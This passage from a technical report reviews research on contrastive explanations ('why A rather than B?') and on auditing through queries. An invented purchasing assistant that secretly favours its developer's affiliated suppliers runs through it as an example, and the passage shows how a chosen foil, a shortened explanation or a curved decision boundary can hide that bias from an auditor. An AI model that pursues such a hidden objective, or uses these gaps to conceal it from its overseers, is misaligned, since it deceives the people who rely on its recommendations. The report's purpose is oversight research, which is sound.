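Random guessing would match people in about five vignettes, so the two small models did little or no better than chance. Llama and GPT-5.2 often agreed with people, but their distributions of answers differed from the human distribution much more than two halves of the human group differed from each other.

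The models' other judgments also did not reliably predict their foil choices. For every model, none of the three judgments did better than treating the alternatives as equally likely. A model could therefore name one event as what might have happened instead and then pick a different one as the question's foil.

Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that the models follow probable word sequences that overlap with human judgments without being grounded in them. The data don't show this, because they contain only the models' answer letters and no record of how the models chose them. The models had no room to reason before answering, and the researchers propose giving them that room next. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

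Besch and Gerstenberg advise stating the foil when asking a chatbot a why-question. This would be good advice for an auditor who picks foils for what they could reveal, even if models guessed unstated foils as well as people do. The two researchers also suspect that people prefer foils for which they already have a coherent explanation, and an assistant with a hidden objective could do the same.

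### Predicting what the person would have chosen

A system can predict what its user would have decided and use that as the foil, instead of interpreting a question. Buçinca and colleagues built such a system for choosing exercises. One model recommends an exercise for a fictional person, and a separate model predicts what most people would recommend. A third component compares the two exercises by intensity, goals and preferences, and keeps only the points on which they differ. GPT-4 then turns these differences into prose.

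One of the fictional people is Natalie, who is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. The system recommends pilates. Its contrastive explanation is that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. The unilateral explanation covers intensity, goals and preferences without mentioning any other exercise.

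The model of human choices was quite simple. The researchers trained it on 100 choices by 20 people, and its predictions of which of two exercises a person would prefer were right 69% of the time. People often disagreed with one another about the same character, so a single model of the average person could not have been very accurate.

The experiment had 628 participants in five groups. They chose among seven exercises for five characters without help, then for 14 characters with whatever support their group received, and finally for five more without help. The table gives the share of correct answers in the last part, adjusted for performance in the first.

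| Support | Correct afterwards | Compared with the predicted foil |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 47% | – |
| Contrastive, user's own choice as foil | 43% | No significant difference |
| Contrastive, random foil | 41% | Marginal (p = .09) |
| Unilateral explanation | 39% | Significantly lower (p = .02) |
| No AI | 32% | Significantly lower (p < .001) |

Using the user's own choice as the foil, which the system doesn't have to guess, worked no better than using a predicted foil and not significantly better than giving a unilateral explanation. But the foil was not the only difference, because users in this group had to decide before they saw the recommendation. Whenever they had already chosen the recommended exercise, they got a unilateral explanation, as there was no disagreement to explain. They also felt less competent, less free in their choices and less connected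 to the AI than the group with predicted foils. So asking users for their foil has a drawback, at least when it means criticising a decision they have just made.

The evidence that a predicted foil beats a random one is only suggestive. Buçinca and colleagues point out that any of the seven exercises would have met some of a character's needs, so even a random foil was fairly sensible. They expect a larger difference in medicine, where a treatment picked at random would often be useless or harmful. They also think a model fitted to each user might find better foils, but did not test one.

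None of the explanations protected people from bad advice. The system gave wrong recommendations for four of the 14 characters, and participants followed them 58% of the time with predicted foils, the same as with unilateral explanations. Across the groups with AI support, people answered 14% of these cases correctly, compared with 29% for people without it. The researchers think the foils may have contributed, because whenever the recommendation was wrong, the foil was an even worse exercise. Anyone who compared the two would have favoured the recommendation.

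This limits what an overseer can learn from the experiment. The system was meant to correct people's misconceptions, and its foil was always a wrong answer. When an overseer disagrees with the system, she can't assume that she is wrong, so she needs foils that might be better than what the system chose.

Showing a foil made participants who rejected the recommendation more likely to choose that foil, and they did so about as often with random foils as with predicted ones.

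### Answering for every foil at once

A system could also avoid guessing an unstated foil. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, describes how to do this for belief-desire-intention agents, which are programs whose designers specify the goals, the ways of achieving them and the conditions for each. If the user names a foil, the agent leaves out every reason that doesn't help explain the difference between the foil and what it did. Otherwise, the agent considers all valid foils and leaves out a reason only if it would do so for every one of them.

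A valid foil is an action that the agent did not take but could have taken instead of the one being explained. Checking every possible course of action would take a lot of work, so Winikoff uses a simpler test. The two actions must lie on different branches of the same choice, and each must be a possible first step of its branch.

In Winikoff's example, an agent can get coffee from a kitchen, from the office of a colleague called Ann, or from a shop. The kitchen requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. A full answer to "why did you get your own card?" contains six reasons:

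1. It wanted kitchen coffee.
2. It had its own card.
3. A staff card was available.
4. Ann was not in her office.
5. It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
6. It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the user asks why the agent got its own card rather than a colleague's, only the second and fifth reasons remain. Without a stated foil, going to the shop is also a valid alternative, and under Winikoff's rules that foil alone requires all six reasons, so the cautious answer is as long as the full explanation.

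A cautious answer can never be longer than the full explanation, since every contrastive answer leaves out parts of the full one, but in a case like this it loses the brevity that makes contrastive answers attractive. Winikoff compared the lengths of contrastive and full explanations for 1,000 randomly generated agents, using stated foils. Once full explanations had more than about ten reasons, the typical contrastive answer stayed roughly the same length while the full one kept growing. Winikoff did not measure the length of cautious answers.

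If an explainer guesses the wrong foil, a contrastive explanation can be worse than a longer, full one. Winikoff asked people to compare the two in six situations, and analysed 104 responses. People preferred the contrastive explanation in two situations and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. In one case where they preferred the full explanation, a robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation took tossing the pancake as the foil, so it said that the robot had a spatula but left out that the first side was done. Winikoff suggests that participants had not been thinking of tossing.

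A poorly chosen foil may also account for the other case. A rescue drone had agreed to guide a first responder but flew towards a charging station because its battery was low. The contrastive explanation was that it flew there rather than charging because it was not yet at the station. Most people would presumably have wondered why it wasn't guiding the responder, but only the full explanation included the low battery.

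In two situations, people who received full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received none. Winikoff speculates that the full explanations were too long or too complex. Like Besch and Gerstenberg, Winikoff recommends letting users state the foil.

An auditor would probably accept the long answer. If the purchasing assistant answered honestly for every valid foil, the answer would mention affiliation as long as it had counted against at least one unaffiliated supplier. But the auditor still would not know which reasons led the assistant to choose A over B. The method also needs a list of alternatives, which a set of offers provides but a language model's open-ended text does not.

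### The model's runner-up or the person's choice

According to Buçinca and colleagues, many existing methods base the foil on the model, usually taking the closest alternative outcome, such as the nearest other class or the model's second-ranked option. A *human-centred* foil is what a person would have chosen or expected. Buçinca and colleagues generated both kinds of foil for ten sets of 100 fictional people, and the two methods picked the same exercise as the foil about 63% of the time.

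For an auditor the remaining cases could be the important ones. Suppose the purchasing assistant scores each offer on price and quality, then secretly adds ten points for affiliated suppliers:

| Supplier | Price and quality | Affiliation bonus | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| C | 78 | 10 | 88 |
| B | 85 | 0 | 85 |

The model-centred foil is C, the runner-up. A and C both get the affiliation bonus, so A's two-point lead over C comes entirely from price and quality. Someone who judged the offers by the declared criteria would have chosen B. A beats B only because of the bonus, so a faithful answer to "why A rather than B?" has to mention affiliation. The runner-up will not always be affiliated, but the bonus makes an affiliated runner-up more likely because it moves affiliated suppliers up the ranking.

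An engineer who wants to know what tipped a close decision can still use a model-centred foil. A human-centred foil is more useful to an overseer looking for a hidden objective, though not necessarily one based on predicting the average person. A model trained on the company's past purchases would learn the habits of its buyers, who may have favoured the same suppliers.

Buçinca and colleagues mention a better source for the foil, the established guidelines that some fields have. They cite earlier research in which clinicians wanted to know how an AI system's suggestion compared with the existing standard of care. The auditor can use the declared criteria in the same way. She can score the offers on price and quality herself, find the one that should have won, and name it as the foil in her question.

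## Computing why a model chose A rather than B

Once the auditor has named a foil, somebody still has to work out the answer. Many systems choose by scoring every option and taking the highest score, so what needs explaining is the gap S(A) − S(B). The simplest kind of score is a weighted sum, S(A) = Σ wₖfₖ(A), where fₖ(A) is option A's value on feature k and wₖ is the weight of that feature. The gap is then

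S(A) − S(B) = Σ wₖ(fₖ(A) − fₖ(B))

Each feature contributes one term, and the terms add up exactly to the gap between A and B. If A and B are equal on some feature, its term is zero however large its weight, which is Lipton's difference condition in arithmetic form.

In an invented example, the purchasing assistant gives price a weight of 0.5, quality 0.4 and affiliation 0.3. A higher price score means a cheaper offer.

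| Supplier | Price | Quality | Affiliation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.79 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.31 |

The assistant recommends A. The auditor can ask why it did so rather than recommend B, C or D, and the formula gives a different answer each time:

| Foil | Price term | Quality term | Affiliation term | Gap |
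| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | −0.10 | 0 | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| C | +0.05 | +0.04 | 0 | +0.09 |
| D | +0.15 | +0.12 | +0.30 | +0.57 |

B is cheaper than A and just as good, so affiliation is the only thing in A's favour. With C as the foil, affiliation cancels out, so the developer could raise its weight from 0.3 to 30 without changing the answer. With D, affiliation accounts for more than half of the gap, but price and quality alone would have put A ahead by 0.27. A complete list of terms would show the favouritism, but an answer that cited only enough to justify the choice could omit affiliation and still be true.

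The cancellation depends on the score being a plain sum. Suppose affiliation doubled the weight on quality instead of adding a bonus. A's quality term against C would then be 0.08 instead of 0.04, so affiliation would affect the gap even though both suppliers have it. There would also be no obvious way to divide the 0.08 between quality and affiliation. Neural networks contain many such interactions. They also rarely have a term labelled "affiliation", so methods for learned models need a substitute for the named terms.

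### The last layer of a classifier

Most neural classifiers end in a weighted sum. The earlier layers turn the input into a list of numbers, h, called its representation. Each class has its own list of weights, w. The class's score is w·h, computed by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The gap between the scores of the fact and the foil is therefore (w_fact − w_foil)·h.

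Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, use this to keep only the part of h that lies along the direction u = w_fact − w_foil. The rest of h, at right angles to u, supports the two classes equally, so discarding it doesn't change the gap between their scores. The method takes a trained classifier, a text, the predicted class and a foil, and returns the reduced representation.

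Nobody can read such a representation directly, so the researchers connect it to features that people understand. They remove a feature and measure how much this lowers the fact's share of the probability that the model gives to fact and foil together. The feature can be a word, which they mask in the input, or a concept such as gender, which they remove by deleting from the representation every direction that a simple linear classifier could use to detect it.

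They tried this on a model that reads short biographies and assigns each person one of 27 professions, with 87.5% accuracy. Removing gender, which is not supposed to matter, changed the balance between "paralegal" and "attorney" by 0.80, where 1 is the largest possible change. In their data, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys are men. The next largest effect was 0.23, for "professor" against "teacher".

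The foil mattered even more when they masked names and pronouns instead. In biographies that the model had labelled "paralegal", that label lost an average of 10.5 percentage points against "attorney" after masking, but only 0.02 against "composer". Someone who asked only why the model had chosen "paralegal" rather than "composer" would have concluded that the model ignored names and pronouns.

Part of this contrast comes from how Jacovi and colleagues measure the effect. A distant foil's probability is close to zero with or without the names, so even a sizeable change in the scores barely changes it. In the purchasing example, deleting the affiliation bonus lowers A's score by 0.30 whether the foil is B or D. An auditor who can see raw scores should check them as well as the probabilities.

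A foil that is close in meaning isn't always needed. The study also covered models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Such models are known to answer "follows" when the two sentences share most of their words, which is a poor reason for that answer. Removing this overlap had an effect of 0.43 when the foil was "neutral" and 0.006 when it was "contradicts". This seems to be because sentence pairs with high overlap in the data are often contradictions but rarely neutral.

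To check the method, the researchers trained a model on texts with inserted marker words that revealed the label, and the method ranked those markers highest. But it requires access to the model's internals, and removing a concept requires examples labelled for it. An auditor would have to suspect that the model uses affiliation before she could test for it this way. If removing affiliation changed nothing, she would know only that the last layer did not use it in a form that a linear classifier can detect.

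### Choosing the next word

A language model writes by repeatedly scoring every *token* in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) and picking a likely one. To turn the scores into probabilities, it divides by a total that is the same for every token. That total cancels when we compare two of them, which leaves

log(p(A) / p(B)) = S(A) − S(B)

A gap of 1 therefore means that A is about 2.7 times as probable as B.

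GPT-2 completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) asked which of the earlier words were responsible. Ordinary attribution methods, which score each input word for its influence, usually point to the word just before the prediction, here "from". That is correct but not very informative, since "from" explains the "-ing" ending but not the choice of verb. The word that matters is "dog" when the foil is "crying", and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

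They made a small change to existing methods. One method, erasure, blanks out an input word and records how far the score of "barking" falls. The contrastive version records how far the gap between the scores of "barking" and the foil falls. Erasure requires running the model again for each input word, so they also adapted two gradient-based methods that need less computation. These estimate how much the gap would change if a word's numerical encoding changed slightly. Each method takes a text, the word the model chose and a foil, and gives every word in the text a score.

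Yin and Neubig tested the methods on sentences in which a grammatical rule determines the right answer. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" is the reason for "themselves" rather than "herself". The contrastive versions generally identified the word that determines the answer, such as "teenagers", more reliably than the original versions did. For most methods, the advantage grew with the distance between that word and the predicted word.

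They also grouped foils by which input words mattered. When the model had chosen "black", one group consisted mostly of other colours and another of words like "Asian", "Italian" and "American". So the foil can determine which meaning of the model's word the explanation addresses.

It is less clear how much this helps people. Ten graduate students in machine learning read texts with two possible next words and had to say which one GPT-2 had rated more likely.

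| Explanation shown | Correct overall | Correct when the model was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 49.8% |
| Gradient × input, contrastive | 65.6% | 52.3% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 47.3% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 52.3% |

Yin and Neubig report that the contrastive versions did significantly better than the ordinary ones, but the gains are under two points overall. In the cases an overseer cares about most, where the model goes wrong, even the best explanations left people only slightly above the 50% they would get by guessing.

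Those tests used single sentences and GPT-2, an old model. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to failures of newer open models on standard tests of following instructions, mathematics, coding and agent tasks. Inputs in these tests can exceed 12,000 tokens. The method starts with the difference between the model's scores for a wrong token and a correct one. It passes this difference backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer until it reaches the words of the prompt.

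They first have to find the two tokens, which is difficult because a long answer has no obvious point where the model chose A over B. For the fact, they take the earliest token at which the answer departed from a correct path. Four language models propose candidates, and people check those that at least two of the models agree on. For the foil, they take the model's highest-ranked alternative that would have put the answer back on a correct path. They also require a gap of more than 1. Only 17% of the failures on agent tasks gave a usable pair, compared with about 20% for instructions and for coding, and 41% for mathematics.

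In one usable case, a user asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without any commas. The smallest model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. With "and" as the foil, the attribution showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had not counted against the comma at all, although it had in a larger model. Attribution exposed most of the usable failures in instructions, coding and agent tasks in this way, and the most common pattern was that the model had given too little weight to something relevant.

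Some failures became clear only from how the gap built up inside the network. In one example, a model had to repeat a request and then give its answer in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, it wrote "First" instead of opening the brackets, with a gap of 5.25 in favour of "First". The prompt's instruction to use brackets had counted strongly towards opening them. Halfway through the network, the evidence for the brackets was stronger than the evidence for "First", but later layers reversed this.

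Many mathematical failures remained unexplained. Tan and colleagues think explaining them would require tracing individual neurons, which they did not attempt. All their models were small, with fewer than eight billion parameters. Their method for finding a foil also requires knowing the correct answer. A purchasing recommendation has no known correct answer, although its fact and foil may simply be the names of two suppliers.

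Generated text causes another difficulty, because a language model predicts each token from the text it has already written as well as from the prompt. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that has written "Le chien est" and continues with "noir". Attribution correctly points to the three French words, but that doesn't explain how the prompt influenced the answer. The paper uses the term *self-attribution fallacy* for treating such a result as an explanation of the prompt's influence.

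Suppose the purchasing assistant writes two sentences praising A's quality before naming A. Contrastive attribution computed at the name would probably point to those two sentences. The auditor would then need to ask why the assistant wrote them, and trace the gap back to the offers.

### Comparing whole responses

An auditor with black-box access can't compute gradients, and she may care more about a whole answer than about any one word. *CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024) offers a method for this situation. The auditor supplies a prompt, the model's response and a scoring function that measures the kind of difference that interests her, such as whether a new response contradicts the original. CELL masks parts of the prompt, has another model fill in the blanks, and sends the edited prompts to the original model. It looks for the smallest edit that produces a response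 with a high enough score, and returns the edited prompt with that response.

In one of their examples, a question mentions right-wing conservatism and the model replies that political trends are complex. When "right-wing" is removed from the question, the model gives the opposite answer. The researchers call this a contrastive explanation, but under this report's definitions it is a counterfactual one.

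CELL found a contradicting response for 58% to 79% of prompts, depending on the model and on how finely it divided the prompt. In a separate comparison, 75% to 85% of its responses contradicted the original, against 12% to 15% for a simpler approach in which a language model rewrites the prompt itself. An automatic classifier judged whether responses were contradictory, and CELL had used the same kind of classifier to guide its search, so the comparison probably overstates CELL's advantage. CELL also limits the number of calls to the model, which matters for long documents because an exhaustive version needed many more calls as documents grew.

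The purchasing auditor could use a scoring function that is high only when the assistant recommends B. If the smallest successful edit removes a line saying that A belongs to the developer's group, she has some evidence that affiliation affected the recommendation. But the search might equally stop at an edit that raises A's price, which would give her no evidence about affiliation.

Comparing two responses is easier when the system under study already scores them, as reward models do. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a language model to propose features, such as unnecessary length, that may explain why a reward model scores one response higher than another.

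### Splitting an agent's reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Many agents estimate a *Q-value* for each action, which is the total future reward they expect if they take that action and then act as usual, with later rewards usually counting for somewhat less. Because a Q-value is a single number, it can't show whether a racing car swerved to reach the goal or to avoid an obstacle.

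Designers often build a reward by adding up several parts, and *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) uses this structure. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each part and chooses actions by their sum. To explain why it preferred one action to another, the method subtracts the two actions' Q-values part by part. This is the same formula as for weighted sums, with types of reward as the terms.

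With ten or more types of reward, the list becomes hard to read, so they define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, made up of two sets of reasons. The first is the smallest set of reasons for the fact that outweighs all the reasons for the foil combined. The second contains the fewest reasons for the foil needed to show that every reason in the first set is necessary.

Applied to the purchasing example with B as the foil, the rule gives affiliation as the reason for A and price as the disadvantage that affiliation had to overcome. This is about as good an answer as an auditor could get. When the foil is C or D, nothing counts in its favour, and the researchers state that both sets are then empty, which indicates that A is better in every respect. For D, this conceals the affiliation term, although it is the largest of the three. Read literally, though, their formula requires a sum greater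 than zero, so it would return the largest single reason, which is price for C and affiliation for D. An auditor using such a tool should find out which version it implements.

The researchers' most interesting result comes from a simulated moon landing. The agent received 100 points for a safe landing and lost 100 for a crash. Its designers also added *shaping rewards*, small extra rewards that guide learning, for things like approaching the landing pad and keeping its speed down. The agent consistently landed safely. But near the pad, where Juozapaitis and colleagues expected the danger of crashing to dominate, the explanations for its choices consisted of speed and distance. The reward for landing safely had hardly any influence there or at most other points. The agent's good landings had not revealed that it was pursuing something other than what its designers mainly cared about.

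It was easy to see because the designers had defined and named the shaping rewards. A preference arising within one of the named parts would be harder to find. If the purchasing assistant learned "quality" from ratings by buyers who liked affiliated suppliers, its favouritism would be counted as quality, even though the explanation's arithmetic would be correct.

The parts also have to be learned properly. One earlier algorithm trained each part as though it alone controlled the agent. In a small grid world, that agent stood next to a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its separate Q-values showed that the part responsible for gold predicted the agent would fetch gold later, while the part responsible for treasure predicted it would take the treasure. The values accurately described the predictions behind the agent's choices, but those predictions were wrong about what it would do. The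 researchers' own algorithm updates every part on the assumption that the agent will take the action with the highest total value. They proved that each part converges to its correct value when the values are stored in a table.

### Simulating the foil, and explaining habits

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists six later works that combine reward decomposition with other methods. Another way to answer a contrastive question is to simulate what would have happened under the alternative. *TalkToAgent* (2025) lets users ask in ordinary language why an agent took action a instead of action b. The foil can be a different action at one moment, a different style (such as more cautious control), or an entirely different strategy.

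*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* likewise supposes that the foil had happened and looks for undesirable consequences. These consequences may be real but have played no part in the choice, so one has to check whether the system predicted them and whether the prediction affected its score.

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) point out in *BXRL* that sometimes a single choice contains nothing to explain. They imagine a music service that plays *The Final Countdown* in response to 10% of all requests. Playing the song is fine on any one occasion, but the service plays it too often.

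They therefore propose explaining a *behaviour measure*, a number that expresses how strongly an agent shows a pattern of behaviour. For a contrast between two actions, the measure is the probability of one minus the probability of the other in the same situation. For a contrast between two situations, it is the difference in the probability of the same action, which corresponds to Miller's bi-factual question. One can average these measures over many situations. The auditor could take pairs of offers that are identical except for affiliation and measure how much more likely the assistant is to recommend the affiliated one.

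Rachum and colleagues describe how to adapt three existing methods to such measures, including reward-based ones, but did not carry out the adaptations. One of the three would trace a pattern back to the training experiences that strengthened it. This could be very useful to an overseer, since it might show whether the favouritism came from a deliberate reward or from a biased set of past orders. The user still has to choose the situations, and a poor selection can miss the pattern. For example, an agent that overtakes other cars from ten metres away may seem never to overtake if the measure covers only cases at twenty metres.

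### When the rules and goals are explicit

If people can read a system's rules, a program can compute contrastive answers by logic. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) takes two cases with different outcomes and produces three formulas. One describes what is special about the first case, another what is special about the second, and the third what they have in common. If we ask why one animal is a dog and another a cat, "cannot fly" doesn't belong in either of the first two formulas, but it may belong in the third because it helps distinguish both animals from crows.

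An answer in this form might list affiliation as something A and C share, whereas plain subtraction would delete it. But the method includes shared facts only when they are necessary to derive the outcomes, so it may also leave affiliation out.

Other versions apply to a single case. In one example, a classifier labels a large white bird with webbed feet a pelican because it has a pouch under its beak. To count as a seagull, a bird must be small, have no pouch, and have either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. The version that looks for the smallest change gives the explanation that the bird would be a seagull if it were small and had no pouch. The version that looks for the shortest reasons adds that it would have a grey wing, because "grey wing" is shorter than "white body and webbed feet". An explanation can therefore include an unnecessary difference just because it shortens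 the formula. Geibinger and colleagues also prove that, under standard assumptions, several of these problems are harder than NP-complete problems, so exact answers take a lot of computation for large sets of rules.

Winikoff's coffee-fetching agent has explicit goals as well as rules. Its options form a tree, in which the choice of where to get coffee lies above the choice of which staff card to use. Winikoff describes the contrastive question as a filter, and the tree shows how naming a colleague's card as the foil cuts the agent's six reasons to two:

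- Goals that lie above both fact and foil drop out. The agent wanted kitchen coffee, but either card would have served for that.
- Conditions attached to those shared goals drop out too, so the answer no longer mentions that a staff card was available.
- Choices made higher up the tree drop out. Ann's absence and the preference for kitchen over shop coffee led the agent to the kitchen branch, but have nothing to do with which card it took.
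- The choice at which the paths to fact and foil separate stays in. The agent had its own card and preferred it to a colleague's.

The filter also leaves out the conditions for anything the agent did before the action being explained. Winikoff reasons that someone who asks about a particular step presumably found the earlier steps unsurprising. This assumption fits a puzzled user better than an auditor, who may have picked the step for other reasons.

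In Winikoff's user study, readers trusted the systems more after filtered, contrastive explanations than after full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 versus 3.0 for the pancake robot and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the rescue drone. The two groups' ratings of the explanations' quality and level of detail did not differ significantly in any of the six situations. Readers of contrastive explanations were more confident that the system had acted correctly in two situations, and felt they understood it better in one.

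These results are modest. Winikoff collected 161 responses and excluded 57 whose participants failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Both systems behaved sensibly, so the extra trust was deserved. The study doesn't show whether people would have trusted a badly behaved system less, and an explanation that leaves out more could leave out the evidence of bad behaviour.

Suppose the purchasing assistant were an agent of this kind, and A and C were two ways of achieving its goal of giving the order to an affiliated supplier. If the auditor asked why it chose A rather than C, the filter would remove that goal because it lies above both in the tree. If she asked about B instead, which is on a different branch, the filter would keep the goal in the answer. The goal would also appear in the full explanation, and she could find it in the tree itself if she were allowed to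 read it.

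## What answers reveal about a decision boundary, and how to check them

An auditor who can't read the purchasing assistant's goals or weights can still send it offers and study the answers. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) works out how many answers such an auditor needs and how much explanations reduce that number.

In the audit that Yadav and colleagues describe, a company keeps its model confidential. The auditor sends an input and gets back the model's output (the *label*) and an explanation of a type both sides agreed on in advance. She then either sends another input or stops and gives a verdict. The number of inputs she sends is the audit's *query complexity*. Yadav and colleagues assume at first that the company answers truthfully. They also assume that the auditor knows the model's family, such as decision trees, but not which member of the family it is.

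The verdict concerns *feature sensitivity*, or whether a particular feature ever affects the label. Their examples are pen markings on an X-ray, which might influence a lung cancer diagnosis, and a home postcode, which might stand in for race in loan decisions. A pair of inputs that differ only in the suspect feature is *responsive* if their labels differ. For the purchasing assistant, a pair could be two sets of offers identical except for one supplier's affiliation.

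The auditor must answer "no" if no pair is responsive. If the share of responsive pairs exceeds ε, she must answer "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ. If the share is between zero and ε, no finite number of queries guarantees the right answer.

### Which objectives leave a trace

A property is *testable* if it is the same for any two models that give every input the same label. Feature sensitivity is testable because whether a pair is responsive depends only on the labels.

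Queries can't reveal some hidden objectives. Two assistants might recommend the same supplier for every possible set of offers, even though one aims at good value for the company and the other recommends good value only to keep its developer's contract. No series of queries can tell them apart, so an auditor who cares about the difference needs access to the model's internals or its training. She may not care, since an objective that never changes a recommendation can't lose the company an order.

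However, if the second assistant would choose differently on even one set of offers, queries could in principle expose it, but the auditor has to find that set. Whether this works also depends on which inputs the auditor may send. Suppose all the affiliated suppliers ship from one warehouse and no other supplier does. An assistant that favours affiliation and one that favours the warehouse then make the same choices on all genuine offers. To tell them apart, the auditor has to invent an offer from an affiliated supplier that ships from somewhere else.

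Truthful counterfactual explanations can save an auditor queries, but they do not let her test any property she could not already test by querying the model. The nearest input with a different label depends only on the labels, so two models that agree on every input's label also have the same nearest counterfactuals.

### Testing pairs at random

In the simplest audit, the auditor ignores explanations and sends random pairs until one is responsive. If a share ε of the pairs are responsive, the probability that n random pairs include none of them is (1 − ε)ⁿ. To bring this below δ, she needs about (1/ε) ln(1/δ) pairs.

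If 1% of pairs are responsive and she accepts a 5% risk of finding none, she needs 299 pairs, or 598 inputs. Reducing the risk to 1% raises the number of pairs only to 459. Rarer favouritism takes many more pairs to find. At a 5% risk, she needs about 3,000 pairs if one in a thousand is responsive, and about 3 million if one in a million is.

### One answer for a straight boundary

A *linear classifier* gives one label if a weighted sum of the features is above a threshold and the other if it is below. Its decision boundary is a straight line, or a flat surface when there are more than two features. Yadav and colleagues prove that a single truthful counterfactual is enough to show whether a feature matters to such a classifier, if it is the nearest counterfactual in straight-line distance.

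A linear classifier's decision boundary is flat, so the shortest path to it from any point meets it at a right angle. The classifier's weights give the direction of that path, so the nearest counterfactual changes each feature in proportion to its weight. It therefore changes only the features with nonzero weights, which can tip the decision for some inputs, and leaves alone those that never matter.

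The weighted sum used earlier for the purchasing assistant is a linear classifier if its input is A's lead over another supplier on each feature. Affiliation is now the share of a supplier that the developer owns, so it can take any value from 0 to 1. The table shows the smallest change that would tie A's score with its rival's. If the change goes any further in the same direction, A loses the order.

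| | Price | Quality | Affiliation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| A's lead over B | −0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Smallest change, against B | −0.20 | −0.16 | −0.12 |
| A's lead over C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Smallest change, against C | −0.09 | −0.072 | −0.054 |

Both changes are in the ratio 5 : 4 : 3, the same as the weights. The contrastive answer to "why A rather than C?" left out affiliation, but the counterfactual includes it because it describes what would happen if A's affiliation fell. A badly chosen foil does no harm to this type of explanation when the rule is linear.

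The auditor learns the weights only up to a common scale and does not learn the threshold, but she doesn't need the scale or the threshold for her verdict. Learning the whole classifier from labels alone takes a number of queries proportional to the number of features.

The result depends heavily on the type of counterfactual. If affiliation can only be yes or no, the nearest change that makes A lose the order to B lowers A's price score by about 0.24 and its quality score by about 0.20, without changing affiliation. Removing the affiliation would also make A lose, but that counts as a change of 1, which is more than three times as far. An auditor who applied the rule would wrongly clear the assistant. The auditor would make the same mistake if the explanation changed as few features as possible, as many tools do to keep their answers short, because lowering the price score by slightly more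 than 0.4 is enough to make A lose.

### Anchors and decision paths

An *anchor* is a range of inputs around the original one in which all or nearly all inputs get the same label. For example, the assistant might report that A would still have won at any price between €90 and €100 and any quality score above 0.6. Such an answer can be true but useless to an auditor. In the worst case, she could already infer the label of every input in the anchor from the original's label, so she needs as many queries as she would without explanations.

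Typical anchors do better. Yadav and colleagues simulated audits of linear classifiers in which the auditor took up to 30 extra labelled points from each anchor. On the Adult data, a standard set of census records for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, the auditor estimated the weights more accurately with fewer than half as many queries.

For a decision tree, the natural explanation is the path of tests that led to the label. The auditor looks for the suspect feature on the path. If the feature isn't there, she changes the input so that it takes the other branch at one of the tests, and asks for another explanation. In the worst case she has to explore the whole tree. The table shows averages over 1,000 simulated audits.

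| Data and feature | Depth of tree | Nodes | Queries using paths | Queries using random testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult, gender | 9 | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Credit default, sex | 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover, wilderness area | 15 | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

Only three of the 188 nodes in the Adult tree test for gender, which helps explain why random testing took so long. In the forest data, testing random pairs revealed the feature almost at once, so explanations could do little to shorten the search.

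This procedure reaches "yes" slightly too early, because a tree can test a feature and reach the same label on both branches. The feature is then on the path but doesn't affect the label. The auditor should confirm a "yes" with a pair of inputs that differ only in that feature. But a path can show her something that labels can't, since two trees may give the same labels for different reasons.

### Why curved boundaries need more questions

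On a curved boundary, the line from an input to its nearest counterfactual still crosses the boundary at a right angle, but its direction depends on where it crosses, so each answer describes only one part of the boundary.

Suppose the assistant favours affiliated suppliers only on orders above €50,000. If an auditor asks about a €2,000 order, it truthfully gives a counterfactual that changes price and quality. If she stopped there, she would clear the assistant, although it favours affiliates on the orders where this costs the company most. If she doesn't know about the €50,000 threshold, she has to ask about many different orders, and the rarity of responsive pairs is a problem again.

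A counterfactual that does change affiliation remains good evidence that affiliation affects the decision, whatever the shape of the boundary. Let x be the original input and x′ its nearest counterfactual. If we restore the original affiliation in x′ but keep its other changes, the result is closer to x than x′ is. It must have the same label as x, because otherwise x′ would not be the nearest counterfactual. So x′ and the restored version differ only in affiliation but have different labels, which makes them a responsive pair.

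The auditor can also run this check herself by sending the restored version as a new query. If the label changes back, affiliation matters, even if x′ was not the nearest counterfactual. She has no such check for the conclusion that affiliation doesn't matter, because an answer that leaves it out shows at most that it did not matter in that case.

### How hard it is to find the nearest counterfactual

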